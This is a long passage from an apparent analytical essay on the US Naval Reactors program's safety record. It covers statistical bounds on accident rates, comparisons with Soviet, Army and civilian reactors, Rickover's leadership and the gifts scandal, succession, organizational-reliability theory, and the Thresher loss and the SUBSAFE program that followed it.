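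One accident per 2,500 reactor-years is the pessimistic end of the range consistent with the record, and the true rate is probably lower. But a rate of one per 2,500 would mean an accident about every 26 years in a fleet of 97 reactors, and most people wouldn't call that safe. Lowering the upper limit to one per 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years in total without an accident. The present fleet would need about another 230 years to reach that total.

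Even the modest limit assumes a constant accident rate. The program had accumulated 1,800 reactor-years when Rickover testified in 1979, so more than three-quarters of the record comes from later years, with different ships and crews. The pooled figure overstates the present risk if the early plants were riskier than today's, and understates it if standards have slipped. Using only the last ten years leaves about 1,000 reactor-years and raises the limit to one accident per 330 reactor-years.

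The safety record doesn't yet cover the full life of the newest reactor cores. The Virginia-class submarines have reactors that should last the ship's whole 33-year life without refueling, but the first of them entered service only in October 2004. The Columbia class, which will replace the current missile submarines, has a new core meant to last more than 40 years. A defect that appears only in the thirtieth year of such a core can't have shown up yet. Because the ships in a class share a design, the defect might then appear in several of them at once, whereas the formula assumes that reactors fail independently.

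Anyone who believes the true rate is far below one per 2,500 must therefore rely on engineering evidence, such as tests, calculations of what could fail, and examinations of used cores. This evidence is a reasonable basis for the belief, and engineers judge most machines that rarely fail in the same way. But the program keeps its detailed safety analyses secret, so outsiders mostly have to trust them without checking.

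Near misses would also help because they are more common than accidents and reveal trends sooner. The program records them but doesn't publish a usable count. Mueller and colleagues explain that as standards rose, the program kept redefining "incident" to include smaller and smaller faults, so the totals can't be compared across years. The changing definition keeps the staff alert but removes one of the best measures of whether the program is getting safer.

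### Is the Navy's record better than that of civilian power stations?

Civilian power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five large reactors have suffered severe core damage, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, which is one per 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of damaged cores in the naval program by the end of 2024 would be about two, and the chance of none would be 15 percent.

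American power stations alone make a fairer comparison, and they have done somewhat better, with one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would have had a 22 percent chance of a clean record. So the Navy's record is better than the civilian one, but luck could account for the difference. American power stations have also had no core accident since 1979, in about 4,500 reactor-years.

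A single year without a serious radiation incident is also less unusual than it sounds. In fiscal 2025 the NRC, the civilian nuclear regulator, recorded nine "abnormal occurrences" nationwide. Most involved medicine or industry, and none occurred at a commercial power station. The Navy's claim is impressive mainly because it covers more than seventy years.

The reactors in this comparison use roughly the same basic technology, since most civilian reactors are also water-cooled, but they differ greatly in size. A big power station produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, many times more than a submarine's reactor. After a shutdown, a small core gives off less heat and is easier to cool, and a ship has the whole ocean to absorb that heat. On the other hand, naval reactors change power abruptly and have to survive the shock of nearby explosions. Civilian reactors spend far more of each year at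 full power, so a civilian reactor-year includes more operation at high power than a naval one.

### The Soviet submarines

The Soviet Navy built a nuclear fleet for the same purpose, in the same decades and on a similar scale. Its reactors had at least five serious accidents:

- In July 1961 the submarine K-19 lost reactor cooling in the North Atlantic. Crew members rigged a makeshift system in intense radiation, and eight of them died within weeks.
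- In February 1965 workers refueling K-11 at Severodvinsk lifted the reactor lid improperly and started an uncontrolled chain reaction.
- In May 1968 part of the fuel failed in K-27, which had a liquid-metal reactor. Nine of the crew died.
- In August 1968 the reactor of K-140 started up by accident in a shipyard and greatly exceeded its rated power.
- In August 1985 workers refueling K-431 near Vladivostok lifted the lid too far. The resulting explosion killed ten people.

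The Soviet and later Russian fleets ran for perhaps 6,000 reactor-years. If the two navies had had the same accident rate, the chance of all five accidents happening on the Soviet side would be about one in 60. The accident count is a minimum and the reactor-year total is rough, but luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

The comparison therefore shows that accidents were more than a remote risk for any navy that put reactors in submarines during the Cold War. It rules out the idea that naval reactors are safe simply because they are small or easy to cool. It also partly controls for the pressures that people blame for accidents, since both navies were in a hurry and kept secrets from the public.

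The Soviet comparison can't show which of the many remaining differences mattered. K-19 went to sea without a backup cooling system, a design failure. Soviet yards were rushing to match American missile submarines, many of the sailors were conscripts, and shore maintenance was underfunded. Secrecy inside the Soviet Navy also kept crews and yards from learning about one another's mistakes. K-11 and K-431 had very similar accidents twenty years apart. If its procedures worked as Rickover described, Naval Reactors would have sent every shipyard a technical bulletin about the first. These two accidents are the best support in the accident record for the program's reporting habits, but a better-designed reactor or a more experienced refueling crew might have prevented the second without any bulletin.

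Neither the British nor the French navy is known to have had a serious core accident, although both have far fewer reactor-years than the US Navy. Britain's record isn't independent evidence, because the United States has shared naval reactor technology with it since the late 1950s, but France developed its own reactors and institutions. A competent professional navy with sound water-cooled reactors may therefore avoid accidents without organizing itself as Rickover did. The Department of Energy says the US program's record surpasses that of every other nuclear program. This is true of the record's length, but nobody can show from the accident counts that American naval reactors are safer than French ones.

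### Three deaths in Idaho

The US Army also had a reactor program. On the night of January 3, 1961, three servicemen were reassembling the control-rod drives of SL-1, a small reactor in the Idaho desert intended for remote radar stations. One of them pulled the central rod out by hand, much farther than the procedure required. The power rose to thousands of times its normal level within a few thousandths of a second. The water around the core flashed to steam, and the explosion threw the reactor vessel upward and killed all three men.

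This comparison controls for more than the Soviet one does. SL-1 dated from the same period as the *Nautilus* prototype and stood at the same government test station. The Atomic Energy Commission owned both reactors, and military operators ran SL-1. Being American, small and military was clearly not enough to make a reactor safe.

SL-1's design was dangerous because moving a single rod could start the chain reaction. American designers later adopted the rule that a reactor must stay shut down even with its most effective rod fully out. People also knew the plant was deteriorating. Strips of neutron-absorbing boron had been flaking off inside the core, which made the reactor easier to start, and the control rods had been sticking. The managers kept operating the plant and let a night crew do the work without an engineer present. Rickover's warning about hoping that things will work out fits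 this case.

However, the Army's program ran only about eight reactors for a few dozen reactor-years, and was never going to get the money or the engineers that went into submarines. SL-1 is famous because it exploded, so anyone looking for a contrast with Naval Reactors will find it first and may not think of the Army's other reactors, none of which killed anyone.

### Why culture and engineering can't be separated

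Every comparison also relies on naval data that come almost entirely from the program itself, and a log with invented readings would look just like a genuine one. The program would have had great difficulty hiding a large release of radioactivity, because monitors in several states and in Japan could have detected it. It could more easily have hidden minor fuel damage that stayed inside a sealed reactor, though many sailors, engineers and shipyard workers would have had to keep quiet for decades. There is no good evidence that it hid either.

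The other weakness is that the program's habits and its machines developed together, so the safety record can't be credited entirely to either. The fuel is rugged enough to withstand combat and keeps radioactive fragments inside even in normal operation, which might protect a careless crew. But Rickover's engineers made it that rugged because they distrusted their own assumptions, so the fuel is partly a product of the culture.

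To separate the two, someone would have to run the same reactors under a different organization. Something like this may happen in the 2030s, when the United States plans to sell Australia at least three Virginia-class submarines, which Australians will operate and maintain. But the same American schools will train the crews, and three submarines would take 25 years to accumulate 75 reactor-years. Even at a rate of one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, they would have a 97 percent chance of no accidents in that time.

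## How much depended on Rickover, and how much on a government monopoly?

American naval reactors may have been safe because of Rickover or the program's government monopoly, rather than its rules and habits. Rickover was an exceptional founder who ran the program for a third of a century, and few organizations will ever have a leader like him. The program also had government funding and no competitors, a combination that is nearly as hard to arrange. If the program needed Rickover, it should have declined after he left in 1982. If a well-funded monopoly is enough, other government monopolies with dangerous machines should have done about as well.

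### Thirty-three years in one job

The Navy nearly ended Rickover's career before the *Nautilus* sailed. It passed him over for admiral in 1951 and again in 1952, and a captain in that position normally had to retire. The Senate usually confirms military promotions without discussion, but in 1953, according to the foreword to Duncan, it withheld approval of the Navy's whole promotion list until the Secretary of the Navy ordered a special board, which promoted Rickover. He reached the mandatory retirement age in 1962 and served for two more decades on presidential waivers renewed every two years.

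Rickover worked hard for his support in Congress. The New York Review of Books, in its April 1982 review of a biography by Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen, describes the letters postmarked "At Sea, North Atlantic" that he sent from submarine trials to members of the few committees that mattered. Eventually he had a memory typewriter installed to produce them. Attack submarines were traditionally named after fish, but he began naming some of them after congressmen.

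A director with this protection could reject a contractor's pump or hold up a ship without worrying about his next promotion. He also stayed long enough to have to deal with his own mistakes when they appeared in the fleet. But the protection belonged to Rickover, not to the post, and it applied however he used it. The Los Angeles Times' *Once a Visionary, He Later Took On Reactionary Role*, a critical assessment from 1986, accuses him of ruining promising careers and killing Navy projects that might have competed with nuclear propulsion.

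### Did harshness make the reactors safer?

Rickover's interviews with officer candidates were famously unpleasant. He shortened the front legs of the candidate's chair so that the person kept sliding forward, which Williams presents as a test of composure. Calm, candid officers are useful in an engine room emergency, but Edward Beach, the submarine officer who wrote the foreword to Duncan, thought the real purpose was to establish dominance. He writes that the conversation seldom touched on nuclear engineering and that Rickover's staff had already screened the candidates. Those Rickover accepted were of top caliber, Beach adds, "as were those he rejected." If so, Rickover's own interviews added little to the selection already made through his staff's interviews.

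Rickover's interviews also drove people away. Polmar and Allen found a case in which he ended an interview and rejected the candidate on learning that the candidate's father was an enemy. A former chief of Navy personnel told them that many young officers had said to him after their interviews that they didn't want to stay in a Navy with such an admiral. The nuclear fleet had taken only volunteers until 1980, when the Navy drafted Naval Academy graduates into it to make up a shortage. A company that treated applicants this way could not have ordered people to join.

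Beach thinks Rickover used fear effectively, because people in shipyards and factories learned what would happen if he found careless work. Fear could plausibly stop a contractor from passing a doubtful weld, but it also gives people a reason to hide their own mistakes. Rickover's methods probably had both effects, and nobody has measured which was larger.

### Who checked Rickover?

On July 27, 1981, Rickover, then 81, took charge of a "crash back" test on the new submarine *La Jolla*, in which the crew reverses the propeller at speed to stop the submerged ship as fast as possible. A submarine controls its depth with fins that deflect the water flowing past them. The fins become less effective as the ship slows, and they push the wrong way if it starts to move backward, so someone has to end the maneuver in time. On the *La Jolla*, the crew lost control of the ship's depth. The incident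 was moderate, and Rickover was blamed both for what he did and for what he failed to do. It may not have been the only such incident. The Los Angeles Times reports that officers aboard at least two submarines thought his hasty orders on sea trials had endangered their ships.

Formally, the *La Jolla*'s captain commanded the ship and Rickover had authority only over the propulsion plant. But Rickover had to approve every nuclear captain, so the captain would have had to contradict, within seconds, the man to whom he owed his command. The program's inspectors, resident representatives and examining boards were there to check people other than Rickover.

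Rickover also accepted gifts from the companies he supervised. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Freezes Contracts at General Dynamics* (1985) reported a Navy board's finding that General Dynamics, the owner of the Electric Boat shipyard, had given him $67,628.33 worth of gifts between 1961 and 1977. Navy Secretary John Lehman sent Rickover a letter of censure and fined the company ten times the value of the gifts. Lehman called many of them "trinkets," but said that Rickover had instigated many of them and that they were "clearly unethical and possibly illegal."

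Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover* itemizes a slightly higher total, including diamond earrings, suit cleaning, 504 chauffeured trips, and the 30 to 50 pounds of fresh fish he requested at each launching. According to Time's *Overrun Silent, Overrun Deep*, the Navy also had evidence of gifts from General Electric, Westinghouse and the Newport News shipyard.

General Dynamics and Rickover both denied that the gifts had affected his decisions, and the fact that he spent his last years in office accusing the company of fraud gives the denial some support. But a denial would not have met the program's own standard, which never let an engineer certify his own work just because he believed he had been honest. Hundreds of chauffeured trips can't have been much of a secret, yet the official finding came eight years after the last gift on the board's list and three years after Rickover had retired.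 Rickover said he passed most of the trinkets on to congressmen and their wives, which would mean that his contractors were paying for presents to members of Congress, the body best placed to restrain him.

Polmar and Allen also write that on the evening in 1963 when the submarine *Thresher* sank, Rickover telephoned the head of the Bureau of Ships to remind him that Naval Reactors was responsible only for the propulsion plant. This was legally correct, but it is hard to reconcile with his lectures about people who blame others.

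In his farewell testimony in January 1982, Rickover defended government regulation of large corporations, arguing that it is "unrealistic to expect any group to truly police itself." He had spent 33 years running an office that mostly policed itself, and the checks that eventually worked on him came from outside the office.

### The handover

Rickover left no successor. Beach writes that he eliminated each potential successor as soon as one appeared, and that he ignored his own declining abilities. Many people expected his senior staff to quit when he was forced out.

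Admiral Kinnaird McKee, a submarine officer who had once served on Rickover's staff, took over on February 1, 1982. He had refused Lehman's suggestion that he first spend six months as Rickover's deputy, because he had seen what happened to heirs apparent. *ADM McKee Oral History Part 2 June 2000* (McKee, 2014) is the most detailed account of what followed, though it is an interview in which McKee naturally puts his own tenure in a good light.

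No single charter had set out the director's authority. McKee helped to write down the existing practice before he accepted the job, and wanted Congress to make it law at once. His allies attached it to an unrelated bill about returning captured German war art, but lobbyists for defense companies got it removed. Both nuclear shipbuilders had hoped that Rickover's departure would make his office more like the rest of the Navy. McKee and his allies settled for an executive order from President Reagan, which Congress made permanent two years later. McKee says that Clinton appointees tried to change parts of the program in the 1990s and "ran up against the law," though he had retired by then and gives no details.

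Almost none of the staff left. A British firm offered one section head more than $300,000 a year, far above his government pay, but he stayed. McKee thought people stayed because they saw that the program's principles would not change.

An early episode shows how firmly McKee held to the idea of a single responsible person. A retired associate of Rickover's proposed that a group of advisers, which he would chair, oversee McKee's work. The Secretary of Energy, who had no technical background, told McKee that he needed some way to have confidence in the program. McKee replied that if the Secretary lacked confidence in him, he should find another officer. This kept responsibility in one place, but the Secretary had a fair point, because he was one of the two officials who could dismiss the director and had no independent way to judge whether to do so.

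### What changed after 1982

McKee kept Rickover's organization, in which more than fifty people had direct access to the director. He also kept the interviews, which he described as "just as tough" but less harsh. Houston, the current director, still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself and led the sea trials of two submarines in 2025. Safety did not decline after the interviews became milder, which suggests that Rickover's abuse of candidates had not made the reactors safer.

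The best sign that the program could question its founder is that McKee made an exception to Rickover's rule against simulators. McKee agreed that beginners should learn on real reactors. But he noticed that even the best operators had never seen what their instruments would show in a serious accident, and that some captains avoided difficult drills under the Arctic ice, where losing propulsion could be fatal. He had a laboratory build a training device small enough to fit through a submarine's hatch. The instructor chose an accident, asked each operator what the gauges would do, and then ran the simulation. An operator who had only memorized a procedure would probably get the prediction wrong.

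McKee also wanted to know how real plants failed. His engineers ran experiments on an old missile submarine, the *Patrick Henry*, to learn what happens in a major steam leak. They studied a reactor coolant leak with the British navy, which had a prototype it was about to close. McKee simplified the emergency procedures as well. Rickover had let cooperation with the British lapse, and McKee restored it by drafting an agreement and signing it with the head of the Royal Navy before going through the usual channels. Rickover's successors thus inherited some of his freedom to act as well as his duties.

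McKee's dealings with Congress's auditors are harder to judge. When several junior auditors arrived to investigate reactor safety, he found that few could follow the technical material. He arranged Saturday classes for their senior colleagues and took those who finished to sea in a missile submarine. Auditors who understand reactors are more useful, but these auditors learned about reactors from the people they were auditing, who also treated them to a memorable trip. The auditors' favorable report of 1991 was much more than a return for these favors, since it came about nine years after that first visit and drew on fourteen months of unrestricted access.

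McKee decided early that Bruce DeMars should succeed him. As a captain, DeMars had told the Chief of Naval Operations that a proposed cheap submarine was unacceptable, and he stood his ground when the chief disliked the answer. Later, when DeMars chaired a promotion board, the Navy Secretary told him to alter its list, and he refused because altering it was against the law. It made sense to choose someone with this record for a job that involves saying no to superiors, but McKee was still an insider choosing another insider. He retired more than a year before his eight-year term ended so that DeMars would be in place before the 1988 election.

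DeMars managed about 176 reactor plants aboard more than 150 ships, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Admiral Bruce DeMars United States Navy Retired*. Rickover had reported 153 reactors of all kinds in 1979, so the program grew after he left, then shrank when the Cold War ended. Houston's installation as director was only the seventh transfer of command in the program's history, according to a U.S. Navy speech at the event. The six directors between Rickover and Houston therefore averaged about seven years each, far less than Rickover's 33 but much longer than most officers spend in a job.

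The program has gone 44 years without a reactor accident since Rickover left, which is good evidence that it no longer needs him. The evidence was weaker at first, because McKee had worked for him and the early successors inherited his engineers and designs. But Houston joined the Navy after Rickover's death. In 2026 he reported that the program had refueled two *Los Angeles*-class submarines with cores that had been in storage for decades, its first refuelings of that class in nearly 15 years. That work required good records from earlier engineers.

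None of this shows that someone else could have built the program. Rickover set the standards and challenged the Navy when no law protected the program. Organizations that want to copy Naval Reactors also have to start without that protection, and they have only one case to learn from.

### One customer and public money

The first evidence that the monopoly mattered is the budget. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* requested $2.346 billion for Naval Reactors, about a fifth more than the year before. Most of the increase was for a new building in Idaho to handle used fuel. The Navy pays for the ships separately. Nearly all of the Energy Department money would remain available until spent, so a project that stopped to replace a bad part wouldn't lose its funding at the end of the year. McKee could not remember Congress ever telling him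 he had asked for too much.

The money lets Naval Reactors test claims in ways that a private firm would struggle to justify. Besides its laboratories, prototype and used-core facility, it has sole use of six of the nine test loops in the government's Advanced Test Reactor, where engineers expose materials to intense radiation before putting them in a ship. Supervision is fairly cheap by comparison. Program direction, the budget line that covers federal staff, is $61.5 million, or 2.6 percent of the request.

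The Navy also can't buy its reactors from anyone else. When late coolant pumps delayed the *Skipjack* by almost a year, it couldn't turn to a rival with a cheaper reactor and looser standards. Engineers at a commercial firm would have known that such a delay might lose the customer.

Keeping to one type of reactor also helps. Lessons from one ship apply to many others, and the pressurized-water plant is forgiving because its power adjusts to demand. When a crew opens the throttle, the engines draw more heat and the water returns to the core cooler. Cooler water is denser and slows neutrons better, so the chain reaction speeds up without anyone moving a control rod. Closing the throttle has the opposite effect. An organization whose product changed completely every year would have neither advantage.

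Military discipline also lets the Navy send sailors through a year of school, keep them aboard for months and punish them for disobeying a procedure. Secrecy hides the program's problems from competitors and most of the press, which gives engineers time to fix them, but it also keeps out people who might notice something the engineers missed.

### What the monopoly did not prevent

Like Naval Reactors, the Soviet submarine fleet and the Army's SL-1 reactor had government money, military operators and no commercial rivals, but both had fatal accidents. So these conditions are not enough to prevent such accidents.

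A comparison within one shipyard supports the same conclusion. In March 1981 the admiral in charge of the Navy's ship construction told a Senate subcommittee that faulty welds and inferior steel had significantly delayed submarines at General Dynamics. He called the standard of workmanship "shocking," according to the Congressional Research Service (1985). The flaws were in the ships' structure, which was the ordinary Navy's responsibility, and false inspection records had hidden some of them. Naval Reactors supervised the reactor plants in the same yard, and no comparable defects in those plants have become public. This is some evidence that its supervision mattered, although structural and reactor welds are different work and the program would have been reluctant to publicize its own bad welds.

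The Navy was the only customer, but it had only two submarine yards to buy from, which made it hard to carry out a threat to stop buying. The Christian Science Monitor's *Rickover says sub yards gouging US on overruns* (1981) reports that Rickover accused both yards of deliberately bidding low and recovering the money later through claims against the government. He wanted the Navy to be able to build its own submarines, partly to find out what they ought to cost. When Lehman punished General Dynamics over the gifts in 1985, he froze some contract negotiations but would not stop all its military work, which he said would be "cutting off your nose to spite your face."

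The program's fuel supply had the same weakness. In McKee's time, only one plant in the country, a commercial one in Tennessee, could make naval reactor fuel. He thought it did a good job, but a serious problem there could have forced the Navy to choose between doubtful fuel and none. Rickover had obtained money for a second, government-owned plant. It qualified to make fuel just before McKee left, and the government mothballed it when budgets fell after the Cold War.

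### Pressure to hurry, then and now

The program had a monopoly at home but still competed with the Soviet navy, which was building submarines faster. This competition imposed deadlines, but it also helped Rickover get money and permission. *Running Critical*, a Los Angeles Times review of a book about General Dynamics, describes how he exploited congressional fears of Soviet naval superiority in 1968 to force the *Los Angeles* class on his civilian superiors.

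Falling behind also hurt Rickover less than it would have hurt a company. The Soviets had faster submarines for years, and critics called him a reactionary, but Congress kept funding his program. Naval Reactors could therefore accept slower submarines while it worked on reliability and quietness. A company whose investors leave when a rival pulls ahead would have had much less time for that work.

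The present pressure is about the number of ships. In May 2026 the Navy announced that its planned *Trump*-class battleships would be nuclear-powered. *Nuclear-Powered Trump Class Battleships Will Reverse One Of The Navy's "Largest Mistakes"* (Trevithick, 2026) puts the cost of the first at around $17 billion, with an order in fiscal 2028 and service no earlier than 2036. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, said in January that nuclear power would take too long for the ship to meet its purpose, but by May he supported it. Navy Secretary John Phelan said in April that nuclear power was unlikely, and lost his job two days later. Reports named disagreements over the battleships as one of several reasons.

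The shipyards have little spare capacity. The two that build nuclear submarines are already struggling to meet demand, and Australia is to get submarines as well. The new *Columbia*-class missile submarines can't be delayed much without leaving a gap in the nuclear deterrent, and the new aircraft carriers are all late. Members of Congress have asked the Navy to prove that the battleships won't damage the rest of nuclear shipbuilding, and they may still block the project.

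The battleship plan follows one of Rickover's rules, since it would reuse the reactor from the *Ford*-class carriers. The greater danger is that it would spread experienced welders, inspectors and engineers too thinly. Houston told the Senate that it was increasingly hard to compete for qualified staff. He also reported that every reactor component for the first *Columbia* submarine would reach the shipyard in 2026, so the reactor plant does not seem to be delaying that ship.

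The budget request shows a less obvious pressure. One of its purposes is to validate design assumptions for ships already in service "to reduce required conservatism," so that they can serve longer. McKee had made a related change by introducing more accurate electronic instruments, which allowed plants to run at substantially higher power with the same hardware. If a gauge may be wrong by several percent, the crew has to stay that far below the limit, so a more accurate gauge lets them run closer to it.

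Rickover's engineers set wide margins because they didn't know exactly how their materials would behave. Examining used cores is a good way to find out, and it is legitimate to trim margins based on the results. But when the Navy is short of submarines, the engineer doing the trimming knows that everyone would like the calculations to support a smaller margin. The published budget doesn't show who checks those calculations or how often a reduction is rejected.

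### What organizational researchers make of it

Scholars have argued since the 1980s about whether any organization can run dangerous technology safely for long. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are eventually inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and each event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to work out what is happening. Complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgment, but tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses. Perrow thought an organization could not do both well, and he put nuclear power stations among the worst cases.

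A Berkeley group that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts looked for organizations that seemed to manage it anyway. They studied air traffic control, an electric utility, and flight operations on aircraft carriers, and their work became known as high-reliability theory. On the carriers they found constant training, plenty of backup, and a strict hierarchy that loosened at busy moments, when decisions passed to whoever knew most. Crews also changed all the time, which the researchers thought helped because everyone was always relearning the job. Rickover blamed frequent rotation for much of what was wrong with the Navy, but he was mainly thinking of engineers and managers, who need to remember why a design is the way it is.

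Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender applied these ideas to nuclear submarines in *Culture and High Reliability Organizations* (1995). They argued that a strong shared culture can make a high-risk system reliable by supporting the formal rules and guiding people in situations the rules don't cover. They gave Rickover a central part in creating that culture. Their account of how this could work is persuasive, but it rests on a single successful case, and a less successful fleet might also have had a strong culture.

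The submarines don't really refute Perrow either. Rickover's plants had simple systems, spare components, wide margins and a self-stabilizing reactor. Each of these makes surprising combinations of failures less likely or gives the crew more time to respond. An engineer who accepted Perrow's explanation of accidents would try to prevent them in roughly this way.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, designed a tougher test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He examined the American military's control of nuclear weapons, which had most of what high-reliability theory recommends, including money, discipline, backup systems and leaders who feared an accident. He found a long series of near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring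 made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors believing that war had begun. An officer had to drive toward the runway to stop them.

In that case the safeguard created the danger. Sagan also doubted that military discipline is always good for safety, because loyal units tend to hide embarrassing mistakes, which keeps others from learning from them. The sailors who kept quiet about the cheating at Charleston fit his description well. His findings weaken the case for crediting Naval Reactors' record to its monopoly, since the nuclear weapons commands had one too. A clean record, for weapons or reactors, is little evidence of how close failures came to disaster, though the commands' defenders can point out that no weapon has ever gone off by accident.

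The table sorts the program's main elements by what each seems to depend on most. The sorting is a matter of judgment, because the US Navy has never run its reactors without a monopoly and has run them without legal protection only under Rickover.

| Element | Depends most on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One person answers for every reactor | Law | Rickover held this power through allies in Congress; his successors have it by statute. |
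| Long terms for the director | Law | Terms have averaged about seven years since 1982, though directors can leave early. |
| Independent checking of the work | Money | Resident inspectors, a second laboratory and test reactors are expensive, but none requires a monopoly. |
| Dissent that reaches the director | Leader | A rule can deliver the objection, but the director decides how to treat the person who made it. |
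| Checks on the director himself | Law | Outsiders dealt with Rickover's gifts; his own staff were in no position to. |
| Personal interviews of officers | Leader | Every director can choose how to conduct them, and McKee dropped the harshness without visible harm. |
| Training on working reactors | Money | The government pays for the plants, and the Navy can order sailors to spend a year learning. |
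| Reporting of small faults | Leader | Discipline makes reporting compulsory, but people still hide faults if they fear the response. |
| Wide margins in design | Money and monopoly | The Navy accepts a larger, costlier ship because nobody else can sell it a nuclear one. |
| Decades of experience with one reactor type | Monopoly | No competitor forces the program to replace a design it understands. |
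| Willingness to stop | Leader, law and monopoly | Someone has to make the decision, keep the job afterwards and not lose the customer. |

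## What happened when submarine builders and NASA borrowed the method?

Rickover warned Congress in 1979 that his program would not work if only parts of it were adopted. An admiral had asked for a single procedure to cure his ships' breakdowns, and Rickover said the man wanted a checklist that would "magically" solve a problem he didn't understand. He told Congress it would do no better if it responded to Three Mile Island by requiring one or two simple procedures.

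One admiral's disappointment is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Two larger attempts to borrow from Naval Reactors are a better test. The Navy's submarine builders made the first in 1963, after losing a submarine and everyone aboard. NASA made the second forty years later, after losing a space shuttle and its crew.

### The loss of the *Thresher*

The *Thresher* was the first of a new class of fast, quiet, deep-diving attack submarines. Rickover was responsible for its propulsion plant, and the regular Navy was responsible for everything else. On April 10, 1963, the *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States, killing 112 Navy personnel and 17 civilians.

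Nobody knows exactly what happened, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to the House Science Committee, contains the Navy's best reconstruction. One or more pipe joints probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew couldn't reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the ship lost propulsion. The crew then tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks. The air was damp and cooled sharply as it expanded, so ice formed in the piping and choked the flow. The ship took on water faster than the tanks could lighten it.

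About 3,000 of the *Thresher*'s pipe joints had to withstand full sea pressure. Fitters had made them by silver brazing, in which molten filler joins two pipes without melting the pipes. A brazed joint can look complete from outside when the filler has reached only part of the gap. During the ship's last shipyard period, inspectors examined 145 joints with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the work not delay the ship. About 14 percent were substandard. If the others were similar, the ship had more than 400 bad joints, though a sample that small is consistent with anything from about 250 to 600. The yard knew the test results, but the ship sailed with the other 2,850 or so joints untested.

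The Navy had replaced every suspect part on the *Nautilus*, but nobody did so this time. Rickover's 1961 requirement for welded joints covered only the nuclear systems, because his authority didn't extend beyond them, so the same submarine had two standards for its joints.

### What the released records settled

The Navy's court of inquiry heard 120 witnesses in eight weeks, mostly behind closed doors, and collected 1,718 pages of evidence, according to Invention & Technology. Very little of it reached the public. The Navy began reviewing the records for release in 1998 but decided in 2012 not to publish them, after declassifying up to three-quarters, according to Lawfare. U.S. Naval Institute's *USS Thresher (SSN-593) Disaster* (2020) reports only 19 public pages of testimony. James Bryant, a retired captain who had commanded a Thresher-class submarine, sued in 2019, and in 2020 a federal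 judge ordered the Navy to start releasing documents.

After about 3,000 pages had come out, Bryant said, "There's no coverup. No smoking gun" (The Independent, *Skipper*, 2021). He found that the Navy's procedures had not kept up with its ships. Nobody had tested the emergency ballast system at the depths the *Thresher* could reach, and the crew's training for a reactor shutdown at depth was inadequate. Some valves had moved while the ship was in dock. Bryant thought the crew took the ship down much too fast on its last dive, without stopping to check for leaks that shock tests might have caused months earlier.

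People still disagree about how the accident began. The Navy still attributes it to a burst pipe and electrical problems. Bruce Rule, a Navy acoustic analyst who had studied recordings from underwater listening stations, later argued that an electrical fault stopped the reactor's coolant pumps and that no major flooding came first. A jet of seawater at that depth would have been very loud, and he found no sign of one. If Rule was right, the brazed joints may not have caused the loss, and the reactor shut down near the start of the accident. In both accounts, the ship sank because it had lost reactor power and could not blow its ballast tanks.

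### Restarting a reactor at depth

The crew needed power within minutes, but the operating rules of the time made that difficult. Former submariners say the rules required the crew to shut the main steam valves after a scram. The heat left in the water and metal of a newly shut-down plant can make enough steam to drive the ship for a short time. But drawing off that steam cools the reactor, and cooling it too quickly strains the metal and could help cause an unintended restart of the chain reaction. Shutting the valves protected the reactor but took away the ship's propulsion, and restarting then took roughly ten minutes.

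After the accident, Naval Reactors changed the procedure. Crews could keep drawing limited amounts of steam for several minutes after a scram, and a "fast recovery startup" let them begin restarting the reactor immediately.

The old rule is an awkward case for Rickover's program because it was conservative by his own standard, assuming the worst credible conditions for the reactor. But for a submarine sinking below its test depth, the worst condition was having no power, so a rule that made sense for the reactor made it harder to save the ship. Someone had to consider the ship's chances of getting back to the surface, taking into account the parts Rickover didn't control.

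### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963, less than two months after the loss. Its practices came partly from earlier flooding accidents and partly from ideas that Naval Reactors had introduced, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

SUBSAFE has the deliberately narrow purpose of seeking "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine will stay watertight and can recover if it floods. Other safety programs cover fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE is not responsible for the ship's ability to carry out its mission. Engineers use diagrams called boundary books to mark every structure, system and component that matters for the program's two aims. Everything inside the boundary has to meet SUBSAFE's requirements for design, material, fabrication and testing.

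Suppose a shipyard has to replace a seawater valve. Before work begins, someone signs a form that authorizes opening that part of the boundary and specifies the work and the standard it must meet. The purchasing and storage records must show that the new valve is made of the right alloy. The welder and the inspector sign for their work, and the yard tests the system under pressure. An independent reviewer then checks the records, which the Navy keeps for the life of the ship. As with reactor parts, a missing record is enough to prevent certification.

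When the whole ship is ready for sea trials, its program manager, who also answers for cost and schedule, presents the evidence to a certifying official. An engineer representing the technical authority (the office that sets the requirements) and someone from the SUBSAFE office must both attend and agree. Any of the three can stop certification until they have resolved a problem. The official must also confirm that they have discussed any dissent. A second review follows the trials, before the ship may operate without restrictions.

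SUBSAFE auditors examine a sample of the work and records on each new or overhauled submarine. They also visit the organizations that do the work, including the shipyards, the fleet and the Navy's engineering headquarters. Every year, headquarters employees watch a video about the *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, with a reminder that people were dying as it happened. Sullivan called such training a way to renew the safety culture, which matters more as fewer staff remember the 1963 sinking.

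The system depends on the honesty of the people who sign its records. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests for steel castings used in submarine hulls, affecting about half the castings the foundry made for the Navy. She pleaded guilty in 2021. No hull is known to have failed as a result, but her false results made the paperwork look complete for three decades.

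### Submarine losses before and after

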